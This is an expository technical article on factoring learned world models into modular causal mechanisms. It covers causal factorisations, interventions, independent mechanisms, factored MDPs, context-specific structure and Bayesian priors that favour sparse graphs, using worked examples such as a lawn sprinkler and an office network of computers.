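# Factoring a learned world model into modular causal mechanisms

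## World models, causal mechanisms and the idea of factoring

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes over time and in response to actions. A gardener has something like one in her head. If she knows the lawn was dry last night and saw clouds this morning, she can estimate how wet the grass will be by noon with or without the sprinkler. In AI, the model is a trained network or a program. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of such models for robots and other agents that act in an environment, defines a world model by its inputs and outputs. The model takes a history of the agent's interactions and, optionally, a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts how the relevant parts of the environment may evolve. The prediction can consist of pixels, objects, physical quantities, or only expected rewards.

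The purpose of such a model is to try out actions without taking them. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) traces the practice back to Dyna, an early system that connected learning, planning and acting through a learned model of what actions do. Around 2019, PlaNet learned dynamics from pixels and used them to plan online. Dreamer followed, improving its behaviour on imagined trajectories. Both needed to predict only the parts of the future that a planner could use. The survey does not count a network as a world model if it only picks actions (a policy) or works backwards from a desired state to the action needed (an inverse model). *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) also excludes video generators whose futures look plausible but don't capture how a system evolves under actions.

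This leaves the model's internal structure open. The simplest choice is a monolithic model, one network that predicts everything from everything. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, argue for splitting the prediction into mechanisms. A mechanism is the rule, possibly random, that determines one or a few variables from the variables that directly influence them. The gardener's knowledge does seem to come in pieces like that (rain wets grass, sprinklers wet grass, she tends to leave the sprinkler off when it rains). But there are many ways to divide a model into pieces, and probability theory alone gives no reason to prefer one of them.

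### One distribution, many splits

One example has three yes-or-no variables: R for whether it rained this morning, S for whether the sprinkler ran, and W for whether the grass is wet. It simplifies a story that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made famous. In his Turing Award lecture, Pearl (2021) recalled using the story many times in his books of 1988 and 2000. His version has a pavement instead of a lawn and also includes the season and the slipperiness of the ground as variables.

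A full probabilistic model of the lawn gives a probability to each of the eight combinations of R, S and W. This is the joint distribution. The chain rule of probability turns it into a product, taking one variable at a time and conditioning each on the ones already taken:

P(R, S, W) = P(R) · P(S | R) · P(W | R, S)

It works just as well starting from the grass:

P(R, S, W) = P(W) · P(R | W) · P(S | R, W)

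A factorisation writes one large distribution as a product of smaller conditional ones. The variables can be taken in any order, with each conditioned on those before it, and the result is always exact. Three variables have six possible orders, and ten have 3,628,800.

A causal graph breaks the tie. It is a diagram with an arrow from each parent to the variable it directly influences, and with no loops. On the lawn, rain has an arrow to the sprinkler (the gardener looks at the sky) and another to the grass, and the sprinkler has an arrow to the grass. To get from the graph to a factorisation, list the variables so that causes come before effects, apply the chain rule in that order, and strike out of each conditional every variable that isn't a parent. What remains is

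P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

Any order that puts causes before their effects gives this same product. Striking out variables is valid if the causal Markov condition holds, meaning that, given its parents, each variable is independent of everything that isn't downstream of it. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) call this product the causal or disentangled factorisation and call the others entangled. They point out that only the causal factorisation has factors that correspond to the mechanisms that generate the data. For example, the factor P(R | W) in the second product above doesn't correspond to a mechanism, because wet grass doesn't cause rain.

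In the lawn example, the causal factorization needs as many numbers as the unfactored table. It needs one for P(R), two for P(S | R) and four for P(W | R, S), which makes seven. The table has eight probabilities, but they sum to one, so it also needs only seven. Factoring saves numbers when arrows are missing from the causal graph. For example, ten yes-or-no variables need 1,023 numbers in a single table, but at most 80 if none of them has more than three parents.

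The arrows are a claim beyond the distribution. Schölkopf and colleagues use the old example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates across Europe. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or something like economic development might drive both, and observational data can't separate these cases without further assumptions. With three variables, the data can sometimes distinguish between graphs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causal Models* (2018) explains that the chain X → Y → Z, its reversal, and the fork X ← Y → Z all imply the same independencies, while X → Y ← Z implies a pattern of independencies that no other graph on those three variables shares, provided no hidden variable influences two of them.

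Knowing the time order of the variables helps more. Pearl proved in 1988 that the distribution fixes the graph uniquely if only earlier variables can cause later ones, every combination of values has nonzero probability, no common cause is hidden, and the graph satisfies the Markov condition with no superfluous arrows. A world model already has the time order, since it predicts later states from earlier ones, but some common causes may still be hidden.

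### Mechanisms, noise and interventions

A structural causal model consists of a causal graph together with one mechanism and one independent noise source for each variable:

xᵢ := fᵢ(parents of xᵢ, uᵢ)

The sign := marks an assignment. The right-hand side sets the left, and not the other way round. For the lawn, with invented numbers, the three assignments could run as follows:

- R := 1 on a random 20% of mornings.
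- S := 1 with probability 10% if it rained and 50% if it didn't, with the noise deciding which way a given morning goes.
- W := 1 if it rained, or the sprinkler ran, or heavy dew fell. Dew is the noise here, and it falls on 10% of mornings.

Drawing the noise and running the assignments from causes to effects produces one simulated morning, and repeating this many times gives the joint distribution. The noise sources have to be independent of one another. If they aren't, the graph is missing a common cause.

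Suppose the gardener's neighbour sees that the grass is wet. The grass is wet on 64% of mornings (20% from rain, 40% from the sprinkler on rainless mornings, and 4% from dew alone), so seeing it wet raises the probability that it rained from 20% to 0.20 / 0.64, or about 31%.

Suppose instead that the neighbour hoses the lawn himself. This is an intervention, a change made from outside to one or a few mechanisms while the rest stay as they were. The assignment for W becomes simply W := 1. In the product, the factor P(W | R, S) gives way to a certainty that the grass is wet, and the other two factors stand:

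P(R, S | do(W = 1)) = P(R) · P(S | R)

The "do" is Pearl's notation for setting a variable from outside. Summing over the sprinkler leaves P(R), which is still 20% because wetting the grass does not cause rain.

The same replacement gives the wrong answer in the entangled product. Replacing P(W) with the certainty of wet grass, while leaving P(R | W) and P(S | R, W) unchanged, raises the probability of rain to 31%, even though wetting the grass with a hose has no effect on the weather. The two factorisations give the same answers about what the neighbour sees, but different answers about what happens when he acts. Likewise, seeing the sprinkler run lowers the probability of rain to about 5%, because the gardener rarely runs it in the rain, but switching it on by hand leaves the probability at 20%.

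The textbook section *11.1 Probabilistic Causal Models* defines a causal network as one in which the probability of each variable given its parents is the same whether someone observes the parents or sets them. For example, if seeing that a light is off and making it go off lead to different beliefs about its switch, then the probability that the switch is up given that the light is off is not a causal mechanism.

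The effects of an intervention travel only downstream. *Causal Models* illustrates this with a gas grill in which the gas level depends on the knob, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. With the knob on high, the meat comes out well done. If someone pours in kerosene and lights it with a match so that the flame is low regardless of the gas level, "flame = low" replaces the equation for the flame. The meat is then rare, but the gas level does not change.

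Schölkopf and colleagues also allow soft interventions, which change a mechanism's function or its noise instead of fixing a variable at one value. An example is a gardener becoming more relaxed about running the sprinkler in drizzle. They add that a structural causal model, unlike a causal graph with probabilities, can answer counterfactual questions about a particular case, such as whether the grass would have been wet yesterday if the sprinkler had stayed off. Answering this requires holding yesterday's noise fixed, which here means asking whether dew fell.

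### The principle of independent causal mechanisms

Replacing one factor gives the right answer only if the others stay the same. The assumption that they will is called the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Schölkopf and colleagues write that a system's variables come from autonomous modules that "do not inform or influence each other", where not informing and not influencing are separate requirements.

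No influence means that changing one mechanism leaves the others as they were. Suppose the gardener shuts off the water for the winter, so that the sprinkler never runs, and (generously) that rain and dew carry on as before. With the numbers from above, the factors move like this:

| Factor | Water on | Water off |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal split** | | |
| P(rain) | 20% | 20% |
| P(sprinkler, if no rain) | 50% | 0% |
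| P(wet, if no rain and no sprinkler) | 10% | 10% |
| **Entangled split** | | |
| P(wet) | 64% | 28% |
| P(rain, if wet) | 31% | 71% |
| P(sprinkler, if wet and no rain) | 91% | 0% |

One physical change alters only one of the causal factors, but it alters all three of the entangled factors. The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is that real changes usually affect only a few causal mechanisms at a time.

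Two mechanisms share no information if knowing one doesn't help you guess the other. For example, knowing how often it rains in a town shouldn't help you guess how water behaves on grass. Schölkopf and colleagues make this exact by encoding each mechanism as a string of bits. Two mechanisms are independent if compressing their strings together saves no space over compressing them separately. They measure compressed length by Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that outputs the string. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the criterion is more a definition than a test anyone could run.

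The variables can still be dependent. Rain and wet grass are strongly correlated, even though the rule for rain is unrelated to the rule for wetting. Similarly, altitude and average temperature are correlated in both Austria and Switzerland, but their joint distributions may differ considerably because the two countries have weather stations at different heights. P(temperature | altitude) should be nearly the same in both countries because the physics is the same, but P(altitude | temperature) need not be.

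The lawn example also shows a difficulty with the principle. A gardener in a rainy county will probably set up her sprinkler differently from one in a dry county, so the frequency of rain carries information about the sprinkler's mechanism. The same difficulty arises with anything that people design, or that evolution adapts, to fit its surroundings. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) offers a partial answer, which is to restructure the variables and the division of knowledge until no mechanism carries information about another. Here that might mean adding the local climate as a variable with an arrow to the gardener's habits. This is sensible, but it makes the principle partly a rule for choosing descriptions, and so harder to refute than a plain claim about the world.

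The idea is older than machine learning. The economist Trygve Haavelmo assumed that changing one equation of an economic model leaves the others as they were. In 1962 Herbert Simon, also an economist and one of the founders of AI, described nearly decomposable systems, in which the parts interact much more weakly with each other than within themselves. His example was a building where temperatures even out within each room in hours but between rooms only over days. Pearl's version is autonomy: a mechanism stays the same when outside influences act on the others. Unlike Simon's idea, autonomy doesn't require weak interactions. The sprinkler has a strong effect on the grass, and the two mechanisms are still autonomous. Schölkopf, Bengio and their colleagues then brought autonomy into machine learning as a guide to what a network should learn. Goyal and Bengio give the example of balls in a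 box, each following its own default motion, so that a predictor has to combine information about several balls only when they collide.

### What factoring is supposed to achieve

Three claims for factored world models need testing, and they don't stand or fall together.

One view is that a learner with reasonable prior beliefs will tend to arrive at small mechanisms without being told to. Posner and colleagues come close to this view when they describe explanation as finding the smallest collection of reusable mechanisms that covers the largest collection of observations, and treat parsimony as a pressure towards such collections. The count of 80 numbers against 1,023 also supports this view. But the causal split saved nothing in the lawn example, so the most economical model may not be the causally correct one.

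Another argument for factoring is that factored models generalise better: they keep working, or recover quickly, when conditions differ from those in training. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) gives the usual reason, which is that only some parts of a causal model need adapting after a shift, whereas a non-causal model needs fine-tuning throughout. Goyal and Bengio contrast E = mc², which ought to hold whatever else changes, with a rule that a country's output grows 5% a year, which may fit one period of history and then fail. The argument assumes that the changes are local and that the learner has found the right pieces. Posner and colleagues concede that larger predictive models might develop the same abilities from scale alone.

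The remaining claim is that people can understand such models more easily. Posner and colleagues promise interpretability "by design", with explicit variables and mechanisms to inspect, whereas a monolithic network has to be analyzed after training. That promise is more doubtful for a learned model, which may have thousands of unnamed variables, than for a model with three variables called rain, sprinkler and wet grass.

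## How a factored world model is represented

The lawn model covers a single morning. A world model has to predict the next moment from the present one, so every variable appears twice, once with its present value and once with its next value, and the arrows run from present values to next ones. A variable's parents are now the present values that directly influence its next value, often including its own. Researchers in automated planning have used this form since the 1990s, largely because a table of transitions between complete states would be enormous.

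### Ten variables, from a million numbers to sixteen

Take ten computers in an office, each either working or down. Together they have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. A monolithic table gives, for each present state, the probability of every next state. The 1,024 probabilities in a row sum to one, which leaves 1,023 free numbers per row and 1,024 × 1,023 = 1,047,552 in all. Each further assumption about the office shrinks the table:

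| Assumption added | Free numbers | Count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,047,552 | 1,024 × 1,023 |
| Next values are independent given the present state | 10,240 | 10 × 1,024 |
| Each computer has at most three parents | 80 | 10 × 2³ |
| Two mechanisms serve all ten computers | 16, plus about 105 bits of wiring | 2 × 2³ |

Under independence, the model needs only one number per computer for each present state, the chance that the computer will be working at the next step, instead of a probability for each combination of next values. The assumption rules out events that affect several computers within the same step, such as a power cut. It is the long-standing requirement that noise sources be independent, applied to a single step.

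The drop to 80 comes from missing arrows, as it does in a model of a single moment, because three yes-or-no parents have only eight combinations of values.

Sharing mechanisms needs a stronger assumption. Suppose the office has two kinds of computer, and all computers of a kind respond in the same way to parents in the same roles. The model then needs only two tables of eight numbers, but it also has to record which table each computer uses and which computers fill its parent roles. Choosing the table takes one bit per computer. Choosing the parents takes about 9.5 bits per computer, since there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to assign three of the ten computers to three distinct roles, and log₂ 720 ≈ 9.5. The roles have to be distinct because a failed file server and a failed print server may have different effects. The total for ten computers is about 105 bits.

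The 80-number model also needs a wiring list, but a shorter one. When every computer has its own table, the order of its parents doesn't matter, so each computer has only 120 possible sets of three parents and the list takes about 69 bits. Sharing therefore removes 64 numbers and adds about 36 bits. Unless the numbers are stored at extremely low precision, this makes the description shorter, and Bayesian reasoning tends to favour shorter descriptions.

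*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey first published in 1999, gives table sizes for a robot that fetches coffee and mail in a building described by six variables, with 400 possible states. The full table has 160,000 entries. If the robot only circles the building, the six variables evolve separately and the factored model needs 66 entries. If it also delivers any coffee it is carrying when it reaches the office, location and coffee influence each other and the model needs 118.

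Actions are represented as changes to individual factors. The 2003 paper *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011) also uses an office network. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty.) When the computers form a ring, they all share one table of four numbers. A working computer keeps working with probability 95% if its neighbour is up, and 47.5% if its neighbour is down. Rebooting a computer is an intervention, like the neighbour's hose on the lawn. It replaces only that computer's factor, so that the computer is certain to work.

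Yu, Ruan and Xing (2024), in *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments*, explain what sharing assumes, using examples that include a scene from the video game StarCraft with two marines and three zerglings (small aliens). Both marines follow the same transition rule, and swapping two zerglings along with all their attributes doesn't change what happens to a marine. The designer supplies the classes rather than having the model learn them. Because the rule is shared, an arrow from zergling position to marine health applies to every zergling-marine pair, so even a zergling at the far end of the map counts as a parent of every marine's health.

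### Dependencies that come and go

The same problem arises with billiard balls, which influence each other only when they touch. Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020) point out in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* that a global graph needs an arrow if one variable can influence another, however rarely. Any ball might hit any other, so every ball is a parent of every other ball. The graph then has no missing arrows between balls to simplify the model, even though hardly any of the arrows matter at most moments.

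A local causal model restricts attention to one region of the state space and keeps only the arrows of the causal graph that are active there. For a robot with two arms, the region could be all the states in which the arms are too far apart to touch. In that region, the graph splits into two separate pieces, one for each arm.

The idea has an older form in probability tables. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (2013), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, a paper from 1996, define X as independent of Y in a context c if

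P(X | Y, Z, c) = P(X | Z, c)

for that particular value c, whatever happens at other values. Their example has three yes-or-no parents and so eight rows. Whenever one parent, U, is true, the other two make no difference. Four rows collapse into one and five distributions remain. A tree can store them by testing U first and looking at the other parents only if U is false. If every computer in the office had a context like this, the 80 numbers would become 50, and the 16 would become 10. For billiard balls, the tree would start by testing whether the two balls are touching.

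Guestrin and colleagues describe an example that doesn't involve physical contact, in which a factory cell that anodises parts may receive them from any other cell. But once the work order specifies a cylindrical part, only the cells with a lathe matter.

Local structure can also be used to generate more training data. Suppose a camera has recorded 1,000 moments at which two balls were moving freely. Any recorded motion of one ball can be paired with any recorded motion of the other, which gives up to 1,000,000 combinations. Pitis and colleagues discard the combinations in which the balls would have collided, because the two balls can't be modeled separately there. They found that agents trained on the remaining combinations and the real data needed less experience to learn.

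*Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022) gives the example of an object that depends on a robot's hand only while the hand is gripping it. A local graph is sparser than a global one in this case, but a model that chooses parents according to the current state may choose the wrong ones in a state unlike its training data. It can then predict badly even if each of its mechanisms is correct.

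*Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) requires each region of state space that has its own graph to have nonzero volume. In continuous time, an ideal collision between two balls happens only at the instant they touch. The states in which they exactly touch have zero volume, so the collision can't have its own graph. In discrete time it can, because the states that lead to a collision before the next step fill a region of nonzero volume. Neural models such as the one in *SPARTAN* (2024) learn such state-dependent graphs from data.

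### Typed mechanisms and bindings

The office model shares mechanisms within one system. Posner and colleagues want to share them across systems, which requires a clean separation between the mechanisms and the wiring. They call the result a Mechanistic World Model and define it as W = (𝒯, Z, ℳ, S):

- 𝒯 is a set of variable types. These play the part that position, velocity or mass play in physics, but the model learns them and nobody has to name them.
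- Z is the set of variables that describe a system, each with a type. It can include fixed properties, such as the mass of a ball.
- ℳ is a library of mechanisms. Each consists of a signature, which lists the types of its inputs and outputs, and a function from inputs to outputs, possibly a random one.
- S is a set of bindings. A binding assigns a particular variable to each role in a mechanism's signature, and it is valid only if the types match.

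For example, a model of three billiard balls can use two mechanisms, drift and collision. The drift mechanism takes a ball's position and velocity and returns its next position. The collision mechanism takes the positions, velocities and masses of two balls and returns their new velocities. The model binds drift three times, once per ball, and collision three times, once per pair. Adding a fourth ball adds one drift binding and three collision bindings but no new mechanism.

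A structural causal model, by contrast, attaches each mechanism to one place in a fixed graph.

Types also reduce the number of possible wirings. In the office, any three computers could fill the three roles, so there were 720 options. If five of the ten variables had one type and five had another, a mechanism that took two inputs of one type and one of the other would have 5 × 4 × 5 = 100 valid choices.

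To learn such a model from several environments, Posner and colleagues propose minimising a sum of three costs, where e runs over the environments:

complexity(𝒯, ℳ, Z) + composition(all Sₑ) + Σₑ prediction error(𝒯, Z, ℳ, Sₑ)

The bindings Sₑ can differ between environments, but all environments share the library ℳ, so a mechanism that works in ten environments adds to the complexity cost only once. Without the complexity cost, the learner could fit each environment with separate mechanisms. To reward reuse, the composition cost must fall as environments share more mechanisms.

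This is a blueprint more than an algorithm. Posner and colleagues give no formula for the complexity and composition costs, though the balance between these costs and the prediction error determines how many mechanisms the learner learns. The four-part definition has no rule for combining two mechanisms that set the same variable, as when two balls hit a third in the same step. The bindings are indexed by environment but not by time, so the collision mechanism itself has to test whether two balls are touching. Posner and colleagues acknowledge that no existing method implements the whole design, though several learn parts of it.

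### Splitting a model into modules with memory

A designer may also want to take apart a large world model that already works. *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the reverse of composition. Its building block is the transducer, a machine that turns a sequence of inputs into a sequence of outputs using a hidden memory. At each step the transducer takes an input x and its current memory r, and the rule T(y, r′ | x, r) gives the probability of each output y and next memory r′.

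To connect two transducers, let the output of one feed the other and multiply their rules:

V(y, z, r′, s′ | x, r, s) = T(y, r′ | x, r) · U(z, s′ | x, y, s)

The combined machine V is also a transducer, and its memory is the pair (r, s). If one memory has 10 states and the other has 20, the pair has 200. A monolithic model has to track all 200 states in one memory, whereas the modules can track 10 and 20 separately. Repeating this step builds longer chains and branching networks, provided the connections contain no loops. The factored models that planners use are a special case.

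For the way back, Boyd and colleagues need a test for whether some outputs Y, with hidden memory R, form a module driven by the remaining variables X. They use conditional mutual information, written I[A; B | C], which measures how much A reveals about B when C is already available. It is zero exactly when A and B are independent given C. Their measure, which they call intransducibility, adds up over all times t

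I[ future of Y and R ; past of X, Y and R | present memory Rₜ, inputs X from t onwards ]

If R is the module's memory, it holds everything from the past that matters for the module's future, so the past adds nothing more and the sum is zero. Boyd and colleagues also prove the converse, that the module exists if the sum is zero. Before removing a module, the algorithm also checks that the remaining hidden variables can serve as the memory for the remaining observations. It removes the smallest set of variables that passes both tests, then repeats on the rest until nothing more can be removed.

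One example is a solar-powered Mars rover. The observations are motor and heater commands, camera images, light, outside temperature, internal temperature and battery voltage. The hidden variables are position, weather, battery state and the true internal temperature.

The camera separates first, with position as its memory, because neither the heater nor the weather affects what terrain the rover sees. Battery voltage alone fails the test because the battery's efficiency depends on temperature, and internal temperature alone fails because the heater depends on available power. Together they pass and become one module. Light and outside temperature then separate as a pair, with the weather as their shared memory, leaving only the commands.

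Factoring lets a designer drop modules that don't matter for a task. On a clear day, with plenty of power, a simulator for training the rover to drive needs only the navigation module. At night the rover stands still, so the simulator can leave out the navigation module and keep the weather module and the combined power and heat module.

Power and heat can have separate mechanisms while influencing each other. In a step-by-step model, one factor describes how present heat influences next power, and another describes how present power influences next heat. Boyd and colleagues set a stricter condition, under which one module's whole history must lie downstream of the other's. Guestrin's ring of computers doesn't split by that standard because each machine eventually affects every other, even though four numbers describe each machine's mechanism. How finely a system divides therefore depends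 on whether the pieces are single-step rules or self-contained modules.

When the memories can't be observed, Boyd and colleagues use a test that needs only the observations. If Y is only an output of X, then Y's past can't help predict X's future once X's own past is known. Light and outside temperature fail this test in both directions. Past light carries information about the hidden weather, and so about future temperature, and past temperature helps predict future light in the same way. The factorization therefore keeps the two together because they share a hidden cause.

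Both tests need probabilities over long histories, which are often infeasible to compute. The answer also may not be unique, since two sets of variables can tie for smallest. The ban on feedback loops is a bigger limitation for world models. For example, if a rover checks its battery before switching on the heater, its future commands depend on past voltage, so the environment affects the agent. Boyd and colleagues leave feedback for later work and report no experiments on trained models.

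### Where the factors don't come apart

Next values can depend on each other even when no variable is hidden. In a variant of the coffee example, the robot has a 30% chance of spilling its coffee as it moves out of the hallway. Suppose the move succeeds 90% of the time. The robot then spills on 27% of attempts. A model that treats next location and next coffee as independent gives a probability of 0.10 × 0.27 = 2.7% to the robot staying put and spilling, which can't happen. The repair is an arrow within the time step, from the next location to whether the robot still has coffee:

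P(location′, coffee′ | state) = P(location′ | state) · P(coffee′ | state, location′)

The product is exact again, but the coffee factor has an extra parent.

The length of the time step matters for a similar reason. Suppose the office model is exact from minute to minute, but someone logs the computers only every two minutes. Each computer then depends on its parents' parents, of which there can be nine. Two computers that share a parent also stop being independent given the last log entry, because the parent's state in the unlogged minute is now a hidden common cause of both.

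Tight coupling has a similar effect. Pitis and colleagues mention the opening break in billiards, where the balls start packed together. The blow can travel through the whole rack within one step, so each ball's next velocity depends on all the others. The problem is the number of parents more than the strength of the forces. If every computer in the office had all ten as parents, the count would return to 10,240. A much shorter time step may make the graph sparse again, since the blow then reaches only neighbouring balls in each step, but the model has to run for many more steps.

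This spread of influence complicates planning even when the one-step model is perfect. A planner usually relies on a value function, which gives the expected total reward from each state. Factored dynamics and rewards don't guarantee a factored value function, as *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (2013) notes. In Guestrin's ring, a failure reaches the next machine in one step and can eventually spread to all of them, so the value of a state may depend on every machine at once. Guestrin and colleagues warn that solving a compact model exactly can remain intractable for this reason. They approximate the value function by a weighted sum of small functions, each covering a few variables, and report results on problems with more than 10⁴⁰ states.

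## Why Bayesian priors can favour small mechanisms

A designer can simply require every variable in a world model to have few parents. Bayesian reasoning can lead to the same choice without that requirement. It compares graphs by their posterior probability, which is proportional to a product of two factors:

P(graph | data) ∝ P(graph) · P(data | graph)

P(graph) is the prior, the graph's probability before any data come in. P(data | graph) is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the graph gives the data, averaged over its parameters:

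P(data | graph) = ∫ P(data | θ, graph) · P(θ | graph) dθ

Here θ stands for all the parameters, such as the numbers in the office model's tables. A preference for small mechanisms can come from the averaging, from how the prior relates the parameters of different mechanisms, or from the prior over graphs.

### What an unused parent costs

Take two machines from the office, a laptop and a file server. A log covers 20 steps, 10 with the server up and 10 with it down, and records whether the laptop was working at the next step. Is the server a parent of the laptop? (To keep the example small, the laptop's own past doesn't matter.)

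The graph without the arrow gives the laptop one probability of working, while the graph with the arrow gives it two, one for when the server is up and one for when it is down. Each probability has a uniform prior between 0 and 1, written Beta(1,1). The two graphs also start out equally likely, so each graph's posterior is proportional to its marginal likelihood, as *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?* (2026) notes. Any preference between the graphs therefore comes from averaging the likelihood over these priors.

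A uniform prior makes every possible count of successes equally probable. With the arrow, each group can have from 0 to 10 working steps, so each count has probability 1/11 and each pair of counts has probability 1/121, or 0.83%. Without the arrow, each possible total over all 20 steps has probability 1/21. Given a total of 10, the working steps split 5 and 5 between the two groups with probability 34%, but 8 and 2 with probability only 1.1%.

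| Working steps (server up, server down) | Probability without arrow | Probability with arrow | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 1.64% | 0.83% | 2.0 to 1 against the arrow |
| 6 and 4 | 1.14% | 0.83% | 1.4 to 1 against |
| 7 and 3 | 0.37% | 0.83% | 2.2 to 1 for the arrow |
| 8 and 2 | 0.05% | 0.83% | 16 to 1 for |
| 9 and 1 | 0.003% | 0.83% | 321 to 1 for |

The graph with the arrow can fit any of these results, but it has to spread its probability over all of them. The simpler graph concentrates on results in which the two groups look alike, and wins when they do. Statisticians call this the Occam effect, after Occam's razor. Dhir, Power and van der Wilk (2023), in *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection*, trace it to the fact that a marginal likelihood must sum to one over all possible datasets. They split it into a fit and a penalty:

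log P(data | graph) = average log-likelihood under the posterior − KL(posterior ‖ prior)

The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the data have moved the parameters from the prior.

Comparing best fits alone would never favour leaving the arrow out. With counts of 5 and 5, the two graphs' best fits tie. With 8 and 2, the best fit of the graph with the arrow makes the data 47 times more probable, and averaging over parameter values instead reduces that advantage by a factor of three.

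The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, is a shortcut for the same calculation. As data accumulate, the range of plausible values for a parameter shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. The average over the prior falls behind the best fit by about that factor for each parameter. In logarithms, with k parameters,

log P(data | graph) ≈ log P(data | best θ, graph) − (k/2) · log n

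so every parameter costs half of log n. The arrow to the laptop adds one parameter, and √20 is about 4.5. BIC therefore gives odds of 4.5 to 1 against the arrow at 5 and 5, and 11 to 1 for it at 8 and 2. The exact odds are 2 to 1 and 16 to 1. BIC drops constant factors, and with 20 observations these still matter.

Evidence against an unused parent builds up slowly. Even if the log covered 2,000 steps and the laptop worked exactly half the time in both groups, the odds against the arrow would be only 18 to 1. Evidence for a real parent builds up much faster. With 80 working steps out of 100 in one group and 20 out of 100 in the other, the odds for the arrow exceed 10¹⁵ to 1. *The relative value of interventional and observational samples* (2026) proves a version of this for two variables with a linear relationship and Gaussian noise. If the arrow is real, the log odds for it grow in proportion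 to the number of samples.

The penalty for adding a parent is larger when a mechanism already has several, because each new yes-or-no parent doubles the table. Giving the laptop a fourth parent turns 8 numbers into 16. Suppose the log has 800 steps, 100 for each of the 8 old rows, and the laptop works exactly half the time whatever its parents' values. If an unused fourth parent splits each row evenly, the exact odds against including it are about 77,000 to 1. BIC gives 400 billion to 1, largely because it bases the penalty for each number on all 800 steps, although only 100 fall in each old row.

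The Occam effect does not always penalise an unused parent. If the server was up for the whole log, the log has no data on the laptop's chance of working with the server down, so both graphs give the log exactly the same probability. The effect removes an unneeded arrow only if the parent has varied enough to show that the child does not depend on it.

### Independent priors on mechanisms

The laptop example ignored the other computers in the office. *Learning Bayesian Networks* (Heckerman, Geiger and Chickering, 2013; first presented in 1994) gives three conditions under which this is legitimate. The records must be complete. The priors on different tables, and on different rows of one table, must be independent, an assumption called parameter independence. A variable that has the same parents in two graphs must have the same prior in both.

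Under these assumptions the marginal likelihood is a product with one factor for each row of each table. For yes-or-no variables with uniform priors it is

P(data | graph) = ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ sᵢⱼ! · (nᵢⱼ − sᵢⱼ)! / (nᵢⱼ + 1)!

where i runs over the variables and j over the rows of a variable's table, nᵢⱼ counts how often that row came up, and sᵢⱼ counts how often the variable was then 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of local scores:

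log P(data | graph) = Σᵢ score(xᵢ, parents of xᵢ)

Adding an arrow into the laptop changes only the laptop's score. In the office, each computer can have up to three of the ten present values as parents, which gives 176 possible parent sets per computer. This makes about 3 × 10²² possible graphs, but only 1,760 local scores to compute. Since arrows run only from present values to next values, picking the best parent set for each computer separately gives the best graph overall.

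Parameter independence makes the mechanism the unit of learning, so the Occam effect acts on each mechanism separately. The assumption itself doesn't penalise arrows. It also expresses the principle of independent causal mechanisms as a prior, because learning one mechanism's parameters doesn't change beliefs about another's. Heckerman and colleagues similarly justify using the same prior in different graphs by imagining a separate causal mechanism between each variable and its parents.

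Geiger and Kern (2025), in *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning*, work out what such a prior does during learning. They use parameters θ for the distribution of a cause and ψ for the mechanism that turns it into an effect. Some records contain both cause and effect, and others contain only the cause. They prove that if θ and ψ are independent in the prior, they stay independent in the posterior:

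P(θ, ψ | all records) = P(θ | all causes) · P(ψ | complete records)

If the prior treats θ, which describes rainfall, and ψ, which describes how rain wets grass, as independent, a learner can learn nothing about ψ from rainfall figures alone. If the prior links θ and ψ, rainfall figures can change beliefs about the mechanism, but Geiger and Kern prove that they do so only by improving the estimate of θ. In their example, the effect is the cause plus noise, θ is the cause's mean and ψ is the noise's mean. With a prior correlation of 0.75, learning that θ is 1 raises the expected value of ψ from 0 to 0.75 before the learner has observed any effects.

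In simulations with 10,000 random draws of the true parameters, a strongly correlated prior slowed the learning of ψ, and extra records of causes alone slowed it further. This is as expected, because the simulations drew θ and ψ independently, which made the factorised prior correct. A correlated prior could be better for a gardener who sets up her sprinkler to suit the local climate. The proofs show that independent priors keep mechanisms separate, but they take the graph as given and so don't show that a learner will find the right mechanisms.

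### Priors that favour short descriptions

The prior over graphs can also favour small mechanisms. A description-length prior gives a model that takes L bits to write down a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the model's prior probability.

Suppose the laptop has ten candidate parents. Naming one of them takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The result of 8 and 2 favoured the arrow by 16 to 1, or 4.0 bits. Subtracting the 3.3 bits leaves the arrow ahead by only 0.7 bits, or 1.6 to 1. This makes sense because, with ten candidates, one may well seem to matter by chance. Heckerman and colleagues suggest a related prior that starts from an expert's graph and multiplies a graph's probability by a constant κ, at most 1, for each arrow that differs. If the expert's graph is empty, each arrow in a graph multiplies its probability by κ.

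Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, build a whole theory of causation on description length. They measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, which they write as K. Their algorithmic Markov condition applies to single objects, such as texts or genomes, each written as a string. Once you have the shortest description of an object's direct causes, nothing else except its own effects helps you compress it further. An equivalent form is

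K(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σⱼ K(xⱼ | shortest description of xⱼ's parents)

up to a constant. The shortest description of everything thus describes how each object arises from its causes.

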